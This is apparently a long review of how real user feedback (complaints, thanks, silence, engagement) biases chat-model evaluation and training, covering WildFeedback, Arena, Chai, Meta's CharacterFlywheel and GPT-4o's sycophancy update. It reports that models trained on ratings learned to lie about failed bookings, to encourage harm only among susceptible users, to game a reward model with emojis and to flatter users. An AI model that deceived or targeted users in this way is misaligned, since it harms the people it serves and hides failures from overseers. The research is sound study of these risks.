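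Suppose users correct a careful model in 10% of its turns, and it fixes half of those mistakes. They correct a careless model in 30% of its turns, and it fixes 70% of them. The careless model would score higher on steerability, 70% to 50%, even though it leaves mistakes unfixed in 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for the careful one. In September 2026, Arena began to score every turn it could judge, so that a model gets credit for being right the first time. Two weeks later, it made a similar change to its measure of how well models recover from failed commands.

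### Turning complaints into comparisons

A complaint identifies a bad reply, but training a reward model or using DPO also requires a better reply to compare with it. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed a way to supply one. They started with 148,715 multi-turn conversations from WildChat and gave GPT-4 a list of nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision or a complaint about a factual error. GPT-4 found signs of satisfaction in 8,186 messages and signs of dissatisfaction in 27,711, together about 6% of all messages.

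GPT-4 then summarised what each user seemed to want, for example concise and direct answers. In one version of the dataset, the rejected reply is the one the user complained about, and the preferred reply is a new one that GPT-4 wrote with the summary as an instruction. In the other version, a smaller model wrote both replies, one with the summary and one without.

The user therefore never saw the preferred reply, and in the second version saw neither reply. Each pair is a model's prediction of a comparison the user might have made. Some pairs were not meant to match the user's wishes, because Shi and colleagues also instructed the models to keep the preferred reply safe in case a user had asked for harmful content.

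Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4's judgments of which messages showed satisfaction or dissatisfaction with those of human experts. For satisfaction, the kappa was 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For dissatisfaction, the source of the rejected replies, it was only 0.50. The researchers say this is similar to how well people agree with one another.

The other check compared judgments of which of two replies better fitted a user's wishes. GPT-4 agreed with a person in 57% of cases, and two people agreed with each other in 63%. In a sample of 500 pairs, GPT-4 judged its own preferred replies to be better more than 70% of the time when it had the summary as a checklist. The figure was about 50% for the smaller models. The researchers discarded the smaller models' pairs that failed this test and kept all of GPT-4's.

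This test checks whether the new reply follows the same summary the model had to follow when writing it. If the summary is wrong about the user, the reply can be wrong too and still pass.

Ana's conversation shows how such a misreading can happen. Her request for a firmer letter would probably be treated as a request for revision, and so as a sign of dissatisfaction. But she had preferred that letter to Q's reply, and she asked for changes because it was worth improving. The letter would become a rejected reply in *WildFeedback* and a chosen one in a dataset of per-turn judgements. Both labels could be right, since a reply can be better than the alternative and still fall short of what someone wants, but a reward model would learn different things from them.

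### Who gives feedback, and for what

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found feedback to be far more common. They labelled every message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. A message counted as feedback if it praised the previous reply, rephrased the request, pointed out a mistake or asked for something missing. In the WildChat sample, 30 of the 34 second messages counted as feedback, and so did almost all messages from the fifth turn on.

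The gap between those figures and *WildFeedback*'s 6% is partly a matter of definition, since a satisfied user might also ask for more detail. Sampling matters too, because the LMSYS conversations came from an earlier study that had picked them for containing feedback. Detection was also unreliable. In the fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback that people had identified, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback. Any figure for how often users give feedback should therefore be reported with the definition and detection method used.

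Praise was the more troubling signal. In both datasets, the messages that led to praised replies were slightly more toxic than average. When Liu and colleagues read these messages, they found that users tended to praise a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. The type of site also mattered. Praise followed the best-written requests in WildChat but the worst-written ones in LMSYS, many of which were attempts to talk the model out of its safety rules. A developer who rewarded every reply that earned thanks would therefore reward some successful attacks.

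Refusals didn't explain the complaints. They made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common among replies that drew complaints as among those that drew praise.

### Noise, or a signal that judges miss

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model write a better reply. For replies that had drawn negative feedback, GPT-4o-mini wrote one new version using the feedback and another from scratch. When a reward model compared the two versions on LMSYS messages, the version that used the feedback won only 19% of the time. That version still won only 48% of the time when the reward model could see the user's complaint. Training models on the rewritten replies gave mixed results, and the researchers describe the signal as noisy.

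In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026), Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend argued that the judges were at fault. They took good answers to 500 hard questions and had Gemini 3 Flash write four faulty versions of each, 2,000 in all. Each version had a different kind of error, such as swapping cause and effect or naming the wrong software library. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, then tried to improve the faulty answers, with or without a message about the problem. The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 real complaints. The table shows the percentage of revised answers that fixed the problem.

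| Data | Model | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| Planted errors | Qwen3 8B | 42.7 | 77.9 |
| Real complaints | Gemini 3 Flash | 70 | 89 |
| Real complaints | Qwen3 8B | 26 | 53 |

Feedback helped every time, and it helped the weaker model most. Yet when a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared the two versions directly, it usually preferred the one written without feedback. The researchers then looked only at cases in which the version with feedback had fixed the problem and the other hadn't. On real complaints, the judge preferred the fixed answer in only 34% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3 8B. (The judge could also declare a tie, so the other cases weren't all votes for the faulty answer.)

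Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that models have trouble judging what they can't improve. As the judge, Gemini 3 Flash recognised Qwen's fixed answer 88% of the time for errors it could repair without help, but 72% for errors it could repair only with feedback.

The results for planted errors are convincing because the researchers knew what was wrong with each answer. The results for real complaints are much less certain. A model decided whether an improved answer had dealt with the complaint, and it agreed poorly with human annotators, with a kappa of 0.24 compared with 0.81 for planted errors. An answer written in response to a complaint also has an advantage on a test of whether it addresses that complaint. It might still be worse in other ways, in which case the judge's preference could be reasonable.

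They also used only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, which a model estimated to be 48% of the total. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a personal preference rather than pointing out a fault in the first reply. So complaints contain information that automatic judges miss, but a developer who wants to improve replies for everyone would have to discard about half of them.

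### Why silence is not approval

Most users don't comment on the replies they get, so estimates of satisfaction depend heavily on how an analyst interprets silence. In *WildFeedback*, GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in 13,582 of 148,715 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447. An analyst who treats silence as approval would conclude that about 91% of the conversations went well, while one who counts only conversations with feedback would put the figure at about 29%. A better classifier wouldn't narrow this range much, because the difference comes from users who gave no feedback to classify.

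In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation with an assistant goes wrong. Eleven were experienced users from technology companies and universities. The other five, including school teachers and retired people, mostly used assistants for simpler tasks such as medical questions and language learning.

Many of the experienced users first repeated or rephrased their request. If that failed, some restarted the conversation and some tried another company's model. Others, short of time, fixed the flawed reply themselves. One stopped giving feedback if the model got basic things wrong more than twice, and another gave up on a task after 15 to 20 minutes. The inexperienced users often abandoned the conversation because they didn't know they could tell the assistant what was wrong.

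Failed conversations can look much like successful ones in a usage log. Someone who copies a bad letter to rewrite it leaves the same record as someone who copies a good one and sends it. A person who restarts the conversation or switches to another company's assistant may leave no complaint.

People who want to complain may not be able to. Several told Sharma and colleagues that they knew what they wanted but couldn't put it into words, or that they found it hard to explain why a reply was wrong. One held back because they were still learning about the subject from the replies. Complaints will therefore be rarest where users know least about the subject and are also least likely to notice mistakes.

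Sixteen interviews can't show how common each reason is, and people may misremember what they usually do. But the interviews do show that silence has no single meaning, and they suggest that its meaning varies between users. If beginners go quiet when they are lost, while experts do so when they have finished, a developer who treats silence as approval will make the product worse for beginners and see no sign of it in the data.

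### What a recorded reaction can establish

As the sales-assistant logs showed, even a clear reaction is evidence only about the reply that caused it. So the complaints in *WildFeedback* don't show how users would have reacted to the preferred replies.

Zhao and Jiang avoided this problem by predicting how the user would react to the reply they actually got, which their log recorded. They refined a set of written rules for making these predictions and kept only changes that improved predictions on conversations held back for testing. The final rules were more than 75% accurate on data where guessing would be 50% accurate. Some of the rules are useful warnings for anyone reading such logs. For example, "OK" may mean only that the user has seen the reply, and sending a message successfully doesn't mean that the user adopted the advice in it.

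This accuracy applies to the old assistant's replies and to users whose reaction was clear. Zhao and Jiang left out conversations that ended in ambiguous silence, and acknowledge that some of those users may have been dissatisfied. They also didn't test whether an assistant that follows the rules satisfies more people.

A predictor can be accurate on logged conversations and still lead to bad decisions about how to reply, because assistants don't choose their replies at random. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 requests are vague, and that the assistant asks a clarifying question for 150 of them and answers all other requests directly. For vague requests, asking succeeds 60% of the time and answering directly 40%. For clear requests, answering directly succeeds 80% of the time. Across the whole log, direct answers succeed 78% of the time and questions 60%. Someone comparing only these overall rates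 would stop the assistant from asking questions, although asking succeeds 20 percentage points more often than answering directly for vague requests, the only ones where it was used.

If the log records which requests were vague, the analyst can compare replies to similarly vague requests and recover the 20 points. This works only if the assistant sometimes asked a question and sometimes answered directly when a request was vague. If it had always asked, the log would contain no direct answers to vague requests for comparison.

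Language models make this kind of analysis easier in one way, because a user's hidden traits can affect a model's reply only through the text, which is on record. Given the same instructions and history, replies differ only because of random sampling. If one history occurred thousands of times, the different replies to it would amount to a small experiment. In practice, long histories almost never recur, so the analyst has to treat similar histories as if they were the same. Comparisons between models lack this advantage when users pick their own model, because a model's fans and critics may write the same words but choose different models.

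Those comparisons require random assignment of models. For its ranking of agents, Arena draws a model at random for each session and compares outcomes such as approvals, praise and complaints between models. Everything after the draw, including corrections and early departures, is partly a result of the model, so path dependence doesn't make the comparison unfair.

As with attrition, random assignment can't recover feedback that users never gave. Suppose two models each get 1,000 sessions and each solve 800 problems. With both models, 80 satisfied users say thanks. The first model's replies end by asking whether they helped, and half of its 200 dissatisfied users complain. The second model's replies don't include the question, and only a quarter of its dissatisfied users complain. Among sessions with praise or a complaint, 44% contain praise for the first model and 62% for the second. Random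 assignment guarantees that the models caused this difference, but the first model solved just as many problems and only made it easier to complain.

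## When the feedback trains the next model

Developers collect comparisons, thanks and complaints partly to train models on them. The trained model then takes part in the next conversations, so a bias in one round of feedback can affect the next round.

### Correction and self-reinforcement

Each round has four steps:

1. The current model talks to people, and its replies become part of the histories.
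2. People judge some of those replies, either directly or through what they do next.
3. The developer trains a new model on the judgements, often by way of a reward model.
4. The new model replaces the old one and produces the next round of histories.

Training changes M in the earlier formula for the probability of a history, where M is the chance that the models generate particular candidates. The mix of people can change too, because if a model drives some of them away, the next messages come from those who stay.

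Suppose many people like finished letters, as Ana does, and P's successor learns to write one before the user has said which country they live in. Some of its letters will cite the wrong law. If users point this out, the next round of data will contain the new model's mistake, and training can correct it. The old data would have been less useful for this, because the old model rarely made that mistake. But if users leave without mentioning the mistake, nobody labels it, and the next model will probably make it too.

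The loop can also reinforce a bias if the users who would have objected leave. Suppose 520 of 1,000 users prefer short replies and 480 prefer long ones. The developer trains the model to write short replies, and after each round 30% of the remaining users who prefer long ones stop using it. If everyone who remains votes and nobody new joins, short replies win 52% of the votes in the first round, 61% in the second and 69% in the third. Nobody's taste has changed, but the developer sees growing approval and may make replies even shorter.

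### Fresh data from the current model

Anthropic's early assistant is good evidence that the loop can correct a model. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models were less reliable for high-scoring replies, probably because the data contained few of them. So roughly once a week, they had crowdworkers compare replies from their best assistant so far, added these comparisons to the existing data, and trained new reward models and a new assistant.

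Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistants, but those assistants had also been trained on about 20% more data and with better settings. To control for this, the researchers trained two assistants with identical settings, only for helpfulness, on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only the base set. The other drew equally from the base set, comparisons of replies that a reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons of replies from the iterated assistants. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the one trained on the mixture.

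Newer data were therefore more useful than the same amount of older data, but the test doesn't show why. The newer replies were both better and closer to what the current assistant would write, and the mixture covered a wider range of quality. The judges were also paid crowdworkers, who had a reason to continue after a bad reply, so the result provides little evidence about mistakes that make ordinary users leave.

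Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's replies more alike, which leaves people with less varied replies to compare for the next round of training. Anthropic partly countered this by deploying several versions of the assistant at once.

A more recent experiment changed only the histories. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a Meta model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained the same starting model twice, once on histories from conversations with the latest version and once on histories from conversations with earlier versions. Meta then randomly assigned users to the two models. The model trained on newer histories had 1.6% higher engagement breadth (how regularly people used the product) and 10.6% higher engagement depth (how much they used it, among those who used it at all). This fits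 the earlier account of covariate shift, although the newer conversations may also have been closer to what users wanted to talk about that month.

Meta's reward models also went out of date quickly. The table shows the percentage of annotators' choices in live conversations that the models predicted correctly. Each row adds a newer batch of training data.

| Training data up to | Tested on Sept. 2024 batch | Oct. batch | Nov. batch | Dec. batch |
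|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8 | 50.3 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| October | 63.4 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 52.1 |
| November | 64.5 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 54.6 |
| December | 64.4 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 66.9 |

The September reward model was no better than guessing on the October comparisons. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy on that batch and lowered it on older batches by at most 2 points, so annotators hadn't simply reversed their preferences. The September model's accuracy also fell on comparisons that followed fixed histories, from 73% to between 56% and 58%, so live conversation can't be the only cause. A developer who keeps optimising against last month's reward model may be following a nearly random signal.

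### Rewarding conversations that continue

Collecting preference comparisons costs money, but every chat log already records whether the user wrote again. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used that signal as a reward on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters.

In the simplest version, a reply counted as good if the user sent another message. The researchers trained a small reward model to predict this. For each new message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. The study didn't use the feedback to retrain the chatbot itself, but the researchers planned to retrain the chatbot and the reward model in turn.

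In tests with randomly assigned users, the reward model made conversations up to 70% longer. One 30-day test compared three versions of it with no reward model at all:

| The reward model predicts that the user | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users still active at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Sends another message | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Doesn't ask for a different version of the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
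| Does the first and not the second | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The signal that lengthened conversations most was the worst of the three at bringing people back. The last column has margins of about 4.5 points, so the difference between the lower two rows could be chance, but the first row is probably lower than both. People who come back haven't necessarily benefited, but the result shows that lengthening today's conversation and bringing the user back next month are different goals. Conversation length also depends on things other than what the chatbot writes. When the researchers delayed each reply by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

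Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, looked for side effects of choosing replies by the reactions they were likely to get. They trained classifiers to predict various reactions, using 3.1 million replies that BlenderBot had given to members of the public. For each conversation history in the test set, BlenderBot wrote 20 candidate replies, and a classifier picked the one most likely to get the desired reaction. Crowdworkers compared the picks with BlenderBot's ordinary replies, and a language model checked them for controversial or unfriendly content.

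| Reaction used as the signal | Wins minus losses against ordinary replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any further message | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A message of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A joyful message of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that would get any answer made the chatbot more provocative and no better liked. The share of controversial replies rose from 17% to 24.5%. The percentages move in steps of half a point, which suggests 200 replies per row. With that sample size, the rise would be about 1.9 standard errors, so it is likely but not certain to be real. Rewarding joy halved the share of controversial replies, but Pang and colleagues warn that it may also steer a chatbot away from serious subjects, such as social injustice.

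They suggest that redeploying an improved chatbot and collecting new feedback could correct such side effects, but that depends on the feedback signal. If users answer a provocative reply angrily, a classifier that detects joy will mark the reply as bad. A classifier that counts any further message as positive will mark it as good, which will make the next chatbot even more provocative.

Both studies used models that are long out of date. In a more recent project, Meta's developers found signals from user behaviour too noisy to serve as the main reward, so they relied on comparisons by trained annotators. They used predictions of whether a user would write again within ten minutes, or give a thumbs-up, only to help select training examples. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

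Version 12 was the exception. On users' conversations, a reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of cases, the best result of any release, but engagement depth fell by 2.9%. On conversations from internal testing, its win rate was only 43.7%. The model had learned to produce replies that scored well rather than replies people liked, and it used far more emojis. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning. Later versions did better, but only because the developers tested each version on real users and tracked features such as emoji use separately from the reward.

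Attrition can also distort engagement depth, because the measure leaves out everyone who didn't use the product that week. Suppose 500 people send 50 messages each and another 500 send 10 each, for an average of 30. If a new version drives away 200 of the lighter users before they send anything, the average rises to 35, although nobody has written more. Breadth would fall, so such attrition can't explain the versions that improved both measures.

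### Learning from what users write next

The content of a user's next message is much more informative than the fact that they sent one. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) found a way to train on that content without a reward model or labels.

Suppose Ana gets a letter and asks for a firmer one. The method computes the probability of each word in the original letter twice, first as usual and then with her request added to the model's instructions. The training signal for a word is

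signal = ln [ P(word | history, next message) / P(word | history) ]

where both probabilities also take into account the preceding words of the letter. If "kindly" had a probability of 0.20 at first and 0.05 once the model had seen her request, its signal is ln(0.05 / 0.20) = −1.39, and training makes the word less likely. Words that fit a firm letter get a positive signal.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations from the WildFeedback dataset. On AlpacaEval, a test of how often a judge prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, one model with 8 billion parameters improved from 49.3% to 51.9%, a smaller one improved from 37.9% to 46.1%, and the other two improved by about a point. The smaller model's score on difficult maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

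The data originally contained about 6,000 more conversations, but the user never wrote again in those, so there was nothing to learn from. Anyone who left after one bad answer therefore had no influence on the new models. The logged replies also came from older OpenAI models, and this experiment covered only one round of training. It shows that follow-up messages are useful, but not what happens when a model keeps learning from reactions to its own replies.

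Checking such lessons with an automatic judge before training on them could remove some of the best ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that judges often fail to recognise an answer that a complaint has helped to fix.

### When users reward the wrong thing

Fresh data correct a model's mistake only if people react negatively to it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when some users reward the mistake instead. In every round, the latest version of an 8-billion-parameter model talked to simulated users, another model decided which conversations got a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers trained the next version on those ratings.

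Within a few rounds, the model learned to do harmful things that its original safety training had almost entirely prevented. When a booking tool failed, for example, the model told users that their booking had gone through. Users couldn't see the error, so they gave the model a good rating.

In one experiment, users talked to the model as they would to a therapist, and only 2% would reward it for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else proper advice. The same thing happened when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility, as long as they differed in some other way. Telling the two groups apart lets the model get good ratings from both, which it couldn't do by treating everyone alike.

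This is hard to detect. A random sample of 100 conversations would contain two with susceptible users on average, and 13% of such samples would contain none. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity found no difference between this model and the original. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved some test scores but did little to change how the model treated susceptible users. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some cases. But in the booking task, the model stopped lying about bookings and began to talk users out of making them.

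The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward harm, so the study shows what training does if such people exist, but not how common they are. The conversations had only one or two turns because training on longer ones was unstable. Collecting new conversations with the current model in every round didn't help, because the ratings were wrong.

### The GPT-4o update

A much milder version of this problem may have affected ChatGPT in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act impulsively. The update had reached all users by 25 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

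The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive response from users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy.

The cause is less certain because the update also included changes to memory and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes that had looked beneficial separately may have made the model more sycophantic when combined. It believed that they had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had probably amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable replies. It reported no test of the same update without the ratings, so how much they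 contributed is unknown. In PRISM-X, models became slightly more sycophantic after training on ordinary comparisons, which suggests that rating buttons aren't the only possible cause.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement OpenAI published a few days earlier, gave the related explanation that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback without fully considering how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. OpenAI promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The explanation describes the gap between a reply's immediate appeal and its Q-value. A developer who wants to close that gap still needs a way to measure the long-term result.

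The trial with users measured ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the model. These measures are close to the signals behind the new reward, so if users tend to rate flattery highly, the trial would have had the same bias that staff needed it to detect. The correction came only after the release, once staff had spent two days monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. Users' reactions may therefore have helped to reveal the problem as well as to cause it.

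### Three runs lost in one night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration of how much a few early judgements can matter. In its experiment, a very small language model (0.6 billion parameters) shopped in a simulated online store. It attempted 30 tasks a day, and after each one a simulated user reacted in words. A second small model read the reaction, without seeing the purchase, and decided whether the attempt had succeeded. Every night, the shopping model was trained on the attempts judged successful, and the new version was used the next day.

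Kongsilp then replaced the early users, who reacted plainly, with users meant to be more realistic. These users might be vague, move on without comment or politely give up. Five runs with them lasted 14 days each, and the model took a daily exam scored from 0 to 100. Models typically started at about 13. In two runs, scores reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 reached by models that learned from the true outcomes. In the other three, scores fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered.

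On that first night, each of the three had learned from one, two or three failed attempts that ended with the user politely giving up. In one case, the model bought nothing, and the user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The second model classified this as a complete success, with 92% confidence.

A few mistakes could do this much damage partly because there was little else to learn from. Runs that relied on users' reactions had at most six lessons on the first night. Each step of an attempt also counted as a separate training example. An attempt without a purchase lasted the full 15 steps, so it had as much weight as five successful three-step purchases.

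The loop then made recovery almost impossible. The models had learned not to buy anything, so nearly all their later attempts failed too, and the only ones that could pass were failures with polite users. In these three runs, between 96% and 100% of what the models learned came from failed attempts. When Kongsilp gave every attempt equal weight and trained only after five new lessons had accumulated, two of five runs still collapsed.

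The pattern held across the 20 runs that learned from users' reactions in the store. Seven of them learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. The other thirteen ended at 28 or higher, except for one that never learned anything. Kongsilp didn't randomly assign the bad lessons, but all the runs started at about the same level. Planting a bad lesson in half of a new set of runs would be a stronger test.

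A more careful reader of reactions helped for a while. It first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% before. If the first day brings five such reactions, the chance of at least one bad lesson falls from 58% to 5%. With the new reader, four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks, and the fifth collapsed after learning from one give-up. But the reader was so strict that the model got only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 the four good runs had declined to between 9 and 22, for unclear reasons. The test also wasn't fully independent, because the guide used to train the new reader included an example almost identical to the give-up described above.

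Real users may be more or less polite than these, and the task was unusually simple, since the main thing the models learned or forgot was to complete a purchase. Three remarks wouldn't ruin a model if a company pooled feedback from millions of people before each update. Pooling removes the effect of bad luck, but it doesn't help if people regularly thank a model for work that has failed.

A second set of experiments shows how that can happen. The model handled customer service requests from simulated customers who couldn't see whether it had changed their booking or order. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the success rate of a slightly larger model fell from 23% to 4%.

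Training only on true successes also had a problem, since about three-quarters of them came from airline tasks, where the models did best. The larger model's success rate rose from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 11% to 6% on retail tasks, and from 32% to 10% on phone-support tasks, which it never trained on. The tests were small, and the fall on retail tasks could be chance. But self-reinforcement would produce this pattern even with a perfect judge, because a model that learns only from its successes gets few examples of the tasks it usually fails.

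## Collection designs and corrections that reduce the bias

A training loop can learn only from the histories in its data, so the most direct remedy is to change which histories people reach.

### Continuing with the rejected reply

After a person picks a reply, the designer can, with a fixed probability of say 10%, continue the conversation with the rejected reply instead. Each candidate then has a known probability of entering the history, and an analyst can weight each conversation by the inverse of that probability. The same weighting corrects for attrition, but here the designer sets the probabilities, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate them.

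Take the earlier example in which half of all people pick the shorter of two replies 80% of the time and the other half pick it 30% of the time, whatever the history. Under a 90/10 split, 540 of 1,000 people continue from a short reply:

| Picked at the opening turn | People | Continue from the short reply | Weight | Weighted count | Short replies win at turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 550 | 495 | 1 / 0.9 = 1.11 | 550 | 66% |
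| Long | 450 | 45 | 1 / 0.1 = 10 | 450 | 41% |

Without weights, short replies win 64% of second-turn comparisons in these conversations. Weighting counts the 45 people who had picked the long reply as 450, which lowers the figure to the correct 55%. Conversations that continue from a long reply also give 55%, so the apparent effect of the history disappears.

The same split can correct the scores of locked-in models. In the two-model example, suppose the rule makes one person in ten continue with the model they rated lower. The later means are again 77.2 for A and 74.3 for B, but the analyst knows whose choice the rule overrode. Weighting those people by 10 and everyone else by 1.11 recovers the true means of 64 and 56.

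### What an override costs

In the table, 45 people account for almost half of the estimate, which makes it noisy. The 540 conversations are only as informative as 196 equally weighted ones.

To see how this depends on the split, let q be the probability of continuing with the chosen reply. An analyst who wants to imitate a coin toss gives a conversation a weight of 0.5/q if it followed the person's choice and 0.5/(1 − q) if it didn't. The average weight is 1, and the average squared weight is

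q × (0.5/q)² + (1 − q) × (0.5/(1 − q))² = 1 / (4q(1 − q))

The share of the precision that remains is roughly the inverse of this, 4q(1 − q), which is 36% for a 90/10 split. Over several turns the weights multiply, and *Estimating Causal Effects for Binary Outcomes Using Per-Decision Inverse Probability Weighting* (2023) warns that such products can become large and make estimates highly variable. The fourth turn comes after three continuations:

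| Split | Precision left at turn 2 | Precision left at turn 4 | People overridden at least once by turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 36% | 5% | 27% |
| 80/20 | 64% | 26% | 49% |
| 70/30 | 84% | 59% | 66% |
| 50/50 | 100% | 100% | 88% |

A 70/30 split is better than a 90/10 split for studying late turns. It overrides about two and a half times as many people but keeps more than ten times the precision.

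Capping the large weights is a common compromise between bias and noise. If the weight of 10 in the example is capped at 5, the 540 conversations give as much precision as 346 equally weighted ones, but the estimate moves from 55% to 59% because capping restores some of the bias. The typical total error rises from 3.6 to 4.8 points. With a tenth as many conversations, noise matters more, and capping reduces the error from about 11 points to 9. Cha and Cha (2025) also say, in *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes*, that moderate capping helps especially in small samples.

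Cha and Cha also combine the weights with a model that predicts the outcome from the recorded data. The combined estimate is correct in large samples if either the weights or the model is correct, and randomising continuation guarantees that the weights are correct. In their simulations, the combined estimate was up to twice as efficient as weighting alone.

### Lessons from health apps

Health researchers already use micro-randomised trials, which repeatedly randomise what each person receives. *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* (Qian, Walton and colleagues, 2021) explains how to choose the probabilities. In one of their trials, researchers had five chances a day to text people a suggestion to be active after weight-loss surgery. They expected people to tolerate about 1.5 suggestions a day, so they sent one with a probability of 0.3 each time. A designer who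 thinks people will accept one override in every five four-turn conversations could similarly divide 0.2 by the three continuations, giving each about a 7% chance of an override. That would keep a quarter of the precision at the second turn.

The results depend on how often people get the treatment. Qian and colleagues point out that a suggestion might help people who get one every other day but do nothing for people who get four a day and have stopped paying attention. Someone whose choices the system has already overridden three times may also react differently to the next override. *Micro-randomized Trials with Categorical Treatments and Binary Proximal Outcome* (2026) presents this dependence as useful, because the estimate shows whether to give the treatment more or less often than the trial did.

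A trial provides no evidence about options it never offers. One walking app never sent suggestions to people who might be driving, so its data can't be used to estimate how suggestions affect drivers. A chat designer may reasonably refuse to continue a conversation from a dangerous reply, but the data will then include no conversations that follow one. Similarly, if the designer overrides a participant's choice only when the preference is slight, participants are spared from continuing with replies they clearly disliked, but the data will lack conversations that follow those replies.

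Researchers also have to choose when to measure the effect. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) measures only immediate outcomes, as most of these trials do. In a conversation, a clarifying question may not help until two turns later, and an immediate measurement would miss that benefit.

Overrides may also make people leave the conversation. If more people leave after an override, the two groups no longer have the same mix of tastes at the next turn, which brings back the selection that randomisation removed. Designers should therefore compare how many people leave after each kind of continuation. They should also tell participants in advance that either reply may continue the conversation, since people who expect their choice to decide this may react to being ignored rather than to the reply itself.

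### Parallel conversations and new models

Letting everyone talk to every model removes the selection caused by lock-in. PRISM-X did this with four models. Participants took 52 minutes on average and earned £12 an hour, so each of the 8,473 conversations cost about 65 pence in pay. But at 13 minutes per model, talking to all 21 models in the original PRISM would take each person four and a half hours, so each person can try only a random subset.

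Tired participants read less carefully, so a model they always rated last would get the least careful ratings. Kirk and colleagues randomised the order of topics and the position of the models on the screen, which spreads the effect of tiredness across models but doesn't remove it.

Drawing new models at each turn, as Arena does after a vote, is easier on participants, who also don't start the turn already preferring one of the two models. But the winning reply still shapes the conversation history, which ends up mixing replies from different models.

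*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* notes that repetition and contradiction appear only over many turns. When a different model writes every reply, no model can repeat or contradict its own earlier replies, so this design hides those faults. It is good for comparing how models continue a given conversation, but not for learning what a long conversation with one of them is like.

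### Branching trees

A project can continue both of two histories instead of choosing between them. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte et al., 2023) describes a public dataset that more than 13,500 volunteers built this way. Each conversation was a tree that started from one opening message. The published settings specify up to two replies to each message, one follow-up to each reply, and a target of nine messages per tree. That is enough for an opening message, two replies, a follow-up to each, and two replies to each follow-up.

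In Ana's case, both the letter and the question about her country would get a follow-up, and volunteers would rank the replies on both branches, so the data would include histories that continue from unpopular replies without needing large weights.

A full tree of T turns needs 3 × (2^T − 1) messages, which is 9 for two turns, 45 for four and 93 for five. REFUEL avoids this growth by branching at only one turn per conversation.

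Kilcher and colleagues also split the work into small tasks, such as writing one message or ranking one set of replies, so that a volunteer who left didn't leave a conversation unfinished. Only 10,968 of the 66,497 trees were complete, mainly because writing opening messages was so popular that 52,159 trees were still waiting in a lottery for selection, rather than because of attrition. About three-quarters of the other trees were complete.

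Some selection remained. The system could halt a conversation tree if more than 25 people skipped replying to a message, so questions that nobody wanted to answer could drop out. A few volunteers also contributed a large share of the data. In a survey of 270 contributors, 41% agreed that the tasks were repetitive.

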